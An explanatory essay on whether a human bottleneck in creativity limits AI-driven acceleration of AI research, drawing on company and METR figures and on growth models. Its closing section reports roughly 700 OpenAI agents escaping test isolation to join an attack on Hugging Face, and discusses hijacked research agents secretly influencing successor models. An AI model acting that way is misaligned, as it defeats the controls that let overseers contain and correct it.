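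A separate survey of 101 research staff asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a different question, 30% of its computing power. These answers show how useful staff find the agents, but not how independently the agents work, since people can also value tools that they have to direct at every step.

The research institute RAND reviewed the public evidence in October. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. An undisclosed system might do so, because companies use models internally for months before releasing them. Sarma and colleagues also complained that no leading company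 systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from ideas that AI generated. OpenAI's interviews, published a month later, provide a little of that information.

### OpenAI's High rating for self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dealing with dangerous AI abilities, has a category for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires a model to be able to fully automate AI research.

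In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rated none of the three GPT-5.6 models as High. In June, METR had independently judged that the strongest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November, rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card at length. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released publicly. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High.

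OpenAI gave the models five tests:

- *Internal Research Debugging* supplies the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and asks why they failed.
- *KernelGen 1P* asks for a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing program does, with the same output.
- *NanoGPT* asks the model to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy.
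- *PostTrainBench Lite* asks it to improve an already trained language model at a particular task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- *MLE-Bench Revised* asks it to train a model on data from a machine-learning competition, then ranks the model's predictions against reference solutions.

OpenAI uses the first two of the five tests for an initial stage and the other three for a secondary stage. Mowshowitz calls Astra's result on NanoGPT "a huge jump". He doubts that the tests give a great picture by themselves, but thinks they are good enough alongside OpenAI's experience of using the model.

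People choose what the model works on in all five tests, and in four they also give it a number to improve, much as they did for AlphaEvolve. A model could therefore do very well on all five and still be bad at choosing what to research. The tests still suit a threshold that refers to an engineer, since a research engineer can be very useful without setting the research agenda.

Infobae reports a poll that seems designed around the same definition. OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with its latest internal model or with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. All but one chose the latest model. The High rating is therefore plausible as a measure of how much help researchers get, but people could still be supplying nearly all of the main ideas.

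### Why code is a poor measure of ideas

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is self-reported and doesn't measure the share of AI research that Claude does.

How much code an idea takes has little to do with how important it is. In the example of sorting the training data, the new idea of putting easy examples first might take ten lines of code, while the tests, charts and launch scripts might take another 990. Claude's share of the code is 99% if the researcher has the idea and writes those ten lines while Claude writes the rest, and 1% if they swap roles.

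The total amount of code can also grow. Suppose a team wrote 1,000 lines a week without AI and now merges 8,000, of which Claude writes 80%. The people on the team write the other 1,600 lines, more than before, even though their share has fallen to a fifth.

An eightfold increase isn't an exaggerated example. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, uses it as the average increase in code output among contributors at Anthropic, based on the company's figures for the second quarter of 2026. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, he modelled how much more research the company's researchers might get done as a result. Let $\beta$ be the share of their time that they spent on coding before AI, and $g$ the number of times faster AI makes an hour of coding. Let $\sigma$ measure how easily extra code can substitute for the rest of their work. If researchers divide their time in the best way, their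 research output rises by a factor of

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

If extra code can't substitute for other work at all, $\sigma$ is 0. A researcher who used to spend half the day coding could then do at most twice as much research, even if coding took no time. As a reader of Kwa's post pointed out, such researchers would also have no reason to produce more than twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that extra code replaces some of the other work, for example by letting researchers try an experiment instead of thinking hard about whether it will work. (It could also mean that much of the code isn't worth writing.)

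When $\sigma$ is close to 1, code output rises by a factor of $g$ and research output by a factor of about $g^\beta$. With eight times as much code, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding gets $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8, times as much research done, while one who spent a quarter of the day coding gets only about 1.7 times as much.

Kwa says that the assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree, so these numbers are best treated as illustrations. Another commenter said his team can now test more product ideas for less money, but finds good ones about as often as before.

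### What it means for Claude to lead

A better measure is Anthropic's figure for the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to Infobae, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. For example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out why a model has got worse at mathematics, then review the answer the next day.

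None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran completely without people, so the figure does not mean that Claude does a quarter of the research by itself. It also doesn't show who thought of the tasks. Even if the index rose to 100%, people could still be choosing every problem by writing the high-level instructions.

Anthropic reported this figure itself and used its own models to make the ratings, which may overstate how much of a task a model did. A constant bias would matter less for the trend, since it is unlikely to create an apparent increase from under 1% to 26% if nothing had changed. But if Anthropic changed the model that did the rating, the bias may have changed too.

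### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to interviews with staff, data on training and computing power, and results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main conclusion, that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

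A narrower calculation, based on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, put the pace at 1.9 times its earlier level, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase.

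People were still directing the work while this happened. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions do not drive progress, although METR saw signs that these will soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He summarized METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If both findings are right, the need for people has not stopped AI progress from accelerating so far.

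In informal polls, staff gave much higher estimates, putting their own productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a person can speed up more than the company does. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for computing power or a colleague's decision.

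Company figures can also be too low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much its progress was accelerating. The company's later estimates rose. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and that the documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure is higher than these because it includes unreleased models.

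METR is more independent than Anthropic, but its work is hard to check. It runs on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR also warns that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in its comparison period.

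### Two papers from an outside test

Agents should do best on well-defined tasks, so a test of open-ended research is more relevant to the creativity argument. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and did all of the engineering themselves. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

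This is independent evidence that an agent can do all the engineering in a research project and still not produce research that experts accept. But it comes from only two projects, and the judges had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. People had also chosen the questions, so even a success would not have shown that agents can choose good ones. The models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the test should be repeated with newer ones.

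### Whether the human share is shrinking

People's share of the tasks is shrinking at both companies. Agents now do much of the coding, troubleshooting and monitoring that researchers used to do, and they are improving at the parts they still often get wrong. It is much less clear that people's share of the decisions is shrinking. At OpenAI, people still set priorities, choose which ideas to test, judge the results and decide what to scale up. The best evidence that this is changing is that a few pretraining researchers gave Codex credit in November, which is too little to establish a trend.

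People may spend a larger share of their time on such decisions as agents take over other work. OpenAI's September report predicts that the hardest work to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. For example, a researcher might spend 30 hours a week building and running experiments and 10 hours deciding what to try. If agents reduced the 30 hours to 5, deciding would go from a quarter of the researcher's time to two-thirds. A survey of researchers' time could then make research look more dependent on people even as agents took over most of the work.

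Researchers are also supervising agents less closely. Infobae reports that in October, agents did 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher per calendar day, or about 40 a week, 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who worked a 40-hour week and spent all of it supervising would have about an hour for each agent-workday, compared with more than 11 hours in May. At busy times, over a tenth of researchers had at least 16 agents running at once. People can still choose the overall direction, but agents must be making many of the smaller choices that researchers once made, such as which possible cause of a failure to investigate first.

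OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that this system could set its own research questions, which is part of the work that OpenAI says people still do. The company's progress so far has mostly been in carrying out tasks that people define, so it is weak evidence about whether the new system would ask good questions.

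## What a human bottleneck would do to an intelligence explosion

If OpenAI built its automated researcher and it turned out to be bad at asking questions, people would still choose what to investigate, and agents would do the rest very quickly. Defenders of the creativity argument conclude that runaway AI progress would then be impossible. Whether they are right depends on how much of the work people still do, and on whether a laboratory can make up for a shortage of human ideas by using more AI.

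### If people always do a tenth of the work

Imagine a research project that takes people 100 days, 10 for choosing the idea and judging the results and 90 for everything else. If AI does the 90 days of work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 days and the project takes 10.9, so it runs about 9 times faster than before. Infinitely fast AI would still leave the 10 human days, so the project can never run more than 10 times faster. In general, if people keep a share $h$ of the work and AI does the rest $s$ times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

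$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about computers with many processors.

This is probably the best mathematical support for the creativity argument. Research would speed up once and then stay near its new pace however good the AI became, so there would be no explosion. The change would still be drastic, since a tenfold speed-up fits a decade of research into a year. The limit is also no more certain than the 10% figure. If people kept 1% of the work, the limit would be a hundredfold speed-up.

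### If better software means more researchers

Amdahl's law leaves out feedback. When AI does research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, analyse this loop with a model that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for research of any kind. Let $A$ be the level of the software, measured so that doubling $A$ halves the computing power needed to reach a given ability. Let $R$ be research effort. Then

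$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k A^{\phi} R^{\lambda},$$

where $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\phi$ describes how past progress affects new progress. If it is below 1, the same effort brings smaller and smaller percentage gains as the software improves. Economists have found this in industries from farming to computer chips, where steady growth takes an ever larger research effort.

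Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling $A$ doubles the number of AI researchers, so $R$ is proportional to $A$, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\phi + \lambda - 1}.$$

If $\phi$ is below 1, the growth rate keeps rising only when

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1.$$

The returns to research are the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If the returns are 1.2, each doubling of effort produces more than enough AI researchers for the next one. If they are 0.8, it produces too few, and growth slows down even though AI does all the work.

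Suppose instead that people still do some of the work, but that human and AI work can partly replace each other. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas formula for this. With an automated share $a$ and a fixed number of people, research effort is proportional to $A^a$, and the condition becomes

$$a \cdot \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1.$$

If returns are 1.2, growth accelerates without limit once more than about 83% of the work is automated, because the automated share multiplied by the returns then exceeds 1. With 90% automated, the product is 1.08, so growth accelerates even though people still do a tenth of the work. With 80% automated, the product is 0.96 and growth slows.

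Growth just above the threshold would hardly look like an explosion at first. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\phi = 0.5$, returns are 1.2. If the first doubling of the software takes a year, the eleventh takes about 9 months when the automated share is 0.9 and about 14 months when it is 0.8. With a share of 0.9, the model reaches infinity after about 37 years, compared with about 15 years under full automation. Real software can't improve forever, so an infinite result means that the model has stopped applying. If a large initial speed-up cut the first doubling from a year to five weeks, the 15 years would shrink to about a year and a half.

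### Why the two models disagree

If people do 10% of the work, Amdahl's law allows at most a tenfold speed-up, while the Cobb-Douglas model allows unlimited acceleration. The two are based on different assumptions about what happens when human work is scarce.

Under Amdahl's law, every project needs its 10 days of human work, however much AI is available. The Cobb-Douglas model lets more AI work make up for less human work. For example, a laboratory short of experienced researchers might run a hundred experiments instead of asking somebody to pick the best three. With an automated share of 0.9, a million times as much AI work produces about 250,000 times as much research effort with the same number of people.

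| Human share | Speed-up under Amdahl's law, with AI 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up | Automated share × returns of 1.2, in the Cobb-Douglas model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 | 1.08 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 1.19 |
| None | 100 | No limit | 1.20 |

The truth probably lies between the two. Kwa's formula for researchers' output covers these intermediate cases, with $\sigma$ measuring how easily one kind of work replaces the other. If AI speeds up 90% of the work, the highest possible speed-up is 10 when $\sigma$ is 0, 100 when it is 0.5, and ten billion when it is 0.9. Any value below 1 therefore limits the speed-up, but the limit may be so high that progress could accelerate for a long time before the shortage of people stopped the acceleration.

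A defender of the creativity argument therefore has to show that people will always do a substantial share of the work and that more AI work is a poor substitute for theirs. The uncertainty inequality is some evidence for the second point, because a human reformulation helped far more than searching within the old formulation. But choosing which of a hundred small experiments to run is a different kind of creative work, and a laboratory can often avoid the choice by running them all.

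The human share may also shrink. If it halved every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the limit under Amdahl's law would double every year, so research could keep accelerating even if some human work always remained. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that people have always had to supply the ideas from outside the technology. He still thinks it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 somebody will be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself, and the system will do it without help.

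### Estimates of the returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that software progress alone could produce an intelligence explosion once AI automates AI research. Their case depends mainly on estimates of the returns to software research. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) argue that the outcome also depends on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. High returns would matter less if software were already close to those limits.

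Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency and effort to have each roughly tripled every year, which gives returns of $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$, right at the threshold. Other estimates of efficiency growth range from 2.5 times a year for the first stage of training large models to 10 times a year for all of software. If research effort still triples, these give returns of 0.83 and 2.1. At 0.83, even full automation wouldn't cause an explosion, while at 2.1, automating half of the work would be enough in the Cobb-Douglas model. The published data are therefore too uncertain to show whether partial automation could cause an explosion.

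Better software can make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. With returns of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those seven points roughly triple research effort. They put this threshold at 15% more research effort per point.

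They then compare this with what Anthropic's engineers reported. Claude gained 16 points between the release of the first Claude Code in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. The engineers estimated that a recent model made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, which would give the loop a little over half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would have to become roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

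This is close to Naam's September 2026 estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but he thinks that improving AI gets harder at every step and that full automation would not change this. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

These averages may hide a recent increase. If the first eight of the 16 points made engineers 1.3 times as productive, and the next eight raised that to 4 times, the later points would each be worth about 14% in the logarithmic measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, just below their 15% threshold. They say the effect is probably growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

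METR's later finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, fits a stronger loop. But it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because that would require acceleration without more people or chips, and Anthropic was adding both. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that some critics attribute Anthropic's progress to rapidly growing spending on computing. METR ruled out only a narrower explanation, faster growth in *training* compute. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

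The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. According to Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went within a few years from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous problems. He thinks both fields contain many easy discoveries that nobody has had the persistence to make. Even if he is right, those discoveries may run out, because a faster search also uses them up sooner.

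### Computing power and time

Even an AI system as creative as any person would need computing power to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

If experiments contribute 30% of research effort in the Cobb-Douglas model and the supply of chips is fixed, the automated share is only 0.7 even when AI takes over all of the human work. With returns of 1.2, the result is 0.84, which is below 1, so there would be no explosion even without a human bottleneck.

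One reply is that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a model takes half as much computing to train, the same chips can test twice as many versions. This helps as long as what works in small models also works in large ones, and often it may not. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that training efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some improvements apparently help only at large scale.

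To show why this matters, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. Let ability be

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T,$$

where $T$ is the computing power used for training. If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100, but raising $A$ further to 1,000 adds nothing until somebody provides more chips. They also point out a weakness in this reasoning. Researchers may have found techniques that suit large models because chips kept getting more plentiful, and they might find other techniques if the supply stopped growing.

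The supply of computing power is growing by about 3.3 times a year, and revenue from better AI pays for more of it. This second feedback loop is slower because companies have to build factories, power supplies and data centres. Local opposition also ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A laboratory could run a million AI researchers at once on its chips, but they might get in one another's way. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam argues from experiments that groups of agents solve many problems faster but gain much less on harder ones. This would mean a low $\lambda$ in the growth model. If $\lambda$ were 0.4 instead of 0.6 and $\phi$ stayed at 0.5, the returns would fall from 1.2 to 0.8. The experimental data are thin, as Naam says, and many people attribute OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier-Stokes problem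 to a large group of agents.

High-quality data could be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that models can generate their own training data most easily where a program can check the answers, so progress might accelerate in mathematics and programming but lag elsewhere.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. Suppose that each round doubles AI's abilities, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. An infinite number of rounds would then fit into 24 months. If a person had to spend a month reviewing each new system, each round would eventually take about a month. Abilities would never reach infinity, but they would grow about 4,000-fold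 each year. A permanent human step can therefore prevent the most extreme kind of explosion and still allow progress far faster than any in history.

### Whether a mind can design a greater one

Two critics deny that the loop could start. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued similarly in the New Yorker, in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), that people with an IQ of 160 can't raise someone else's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than creating a mind greater than their own.

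Chollet's observation is true, but people could have said the same about every invention until somebody made it. Hardly any of those billions of people tried to build a mind, and nobody had a fast enough computer until recently. The problem with Chiang's comparison is that developers routinely copy a program, change a thousand copies in different ways and keep the one that does best on a test, which nobody can do with a person's brain.

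Chollet and Chiang have a better argument, which is that individuals owe most of their abilities to culture, so self-improvement happens in civilization as a whole rather than in a single brain. Chollet points out that children who grow up without human contact don't develop human intelligence.

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued that children have nearly always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could manage without them. The failure of isolated children therefore doesn't show that a mind that can manage alone is impossible to design. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, an earlier, Go-only version of AlphaZero. Human Go masters depend on stronger teachers and a huge stock of past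 games, while AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing itself. He added that human civilization as a whole also developed without an outside teacher.

AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a program doesn't always need human culture, but AI research has no equivalent of Go's fixed rule for who wins.

Chollet also argued that every intelligence is specialized, as an octopus's mind is for being an octopus and a human's is for being human. Yudkowsky replied that some minds are much more general than others, since people can work on the Moon and octopuses can't. A simpler example of generality is a rule that predicts coin flips from how often heads has come up so far. It assumes nothing about whether the coin is biased, yet after a couple of hundred flips it predicts almost as well as a rule designed for that particular coin.

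The strongest argument in Chollet's essay is that scientific progress has been roughly linear, even though science uses its results to produce more results and the number of scientists has grown enormously. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of the essay, but he thinks science has been accelerating because people use it to build better tools, such as computer simulations that help physicists. Even if Chollet is right, his evidence only suggests a low $\phi$ in the growth model. Scientific discoveries don't directly create more scientists, whereas an explosion depends on what happens when each improvement also supplies more researchers.

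A machine could keep designing minds more intelligent than itself without ever causing an intelligence explosion. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy describes a machine that improves itself at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Increasing its intelligence from 100 to 10,000 would only double its rate of improvement, so its progress would be only slightly faster than linear.

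Yudkowsky, by contrast, predicted in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) that at some point an AI system would leave everything else far behind within weeks or hours. His reply to Chollet, as he says himself, doesn't try to establish this. It rebuts several arguments that an explosion is impossible, but the speed of one would depend on quantities such as the returns to research and the supply of chips, which neither he nor Chollet estimated.

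### What follows for catastrophic risk

A faster pace leaves less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond to it. If research ran nine times as fast, METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would have covered nearly two years of work at the old pace, and its findings would describe models the company had long since replaced.

If people permanently kept 10% of the work, an intelligence explosion would be close to the worst case under Amdahl's law, in which the human share limits the overall speedup. Researchers could also slow or stop a project they thought too dangerous by refusing to work on it, because a company could not continue without them. A government that wanted a pause would know whose work had to stop. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. A slowdown or pause would be easier to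 arrange while AI research still needs people.

But a person who supplies ideas isn't necessarily checking for danger. A researcher could choose every experiment and still miss a flaw in the million lines of code that agents wrote to run them. *Iron Makes Iron* calls much of the fear of recursive self-improvement overblown, but still insists that people must stay in control in practice and not just in name. It would be unwise to rely on a shortage of human creativity for that control, since companies have a strong commercial reason to eliminate the shortage.

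**As the human bottleneck shrinks**, most of the acceleration comes late. In the table, cutting the human share from 50% to 10% raises the speed-up from 2 to about 9, and cutting it from 10% to 1% raises it to 50. So if AI takes over most of the work without disaster, that may be a poor guide to how the rest will go. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says the period when the most extreme risks emerge is the one "where it’s most important to go slowly and cautiously". The article adds that people may find it harder to understand AI systems designed by other AI systems, so oversight could get worse just as it becomes more urgent.

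**With no human bottleneck**, the outcome depends on the returns and on computing power. If both are high enough, there could be an explosion. If not, there could still be a burst of rapid progress before growth slowed, and even a short burst might upset the balance between rivals. Suppose a laboratory is six months ahead of its rival when its research suddenly becomes ten times as fast. In the six months the rival needed to reach where the leader had been, the leader would do work that would once have taken five years. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power this way, and that developers would have less time to find out whether a new system had dangerous goals. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a survey of 25 AI experts in which 23 said that automating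 AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called the risk severe and urgent.

Some serious dangers don't depend on which of these is true. In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the website Hugging Face that July, during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated. The attack didn't require recursive self-improvement. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents inside AI companies already have access to the most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of one could secretly influence the systems it helps to build. Smith doubts that the intelligence explosion should dominate discussions of AI safety as much as it does. Barak made a similar point in his response to Chollet, where he doubted the usual story of an explosion but still agreed with "the alarmists" that people should worry about powerful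 technology whose behaviour they can't fully predict.
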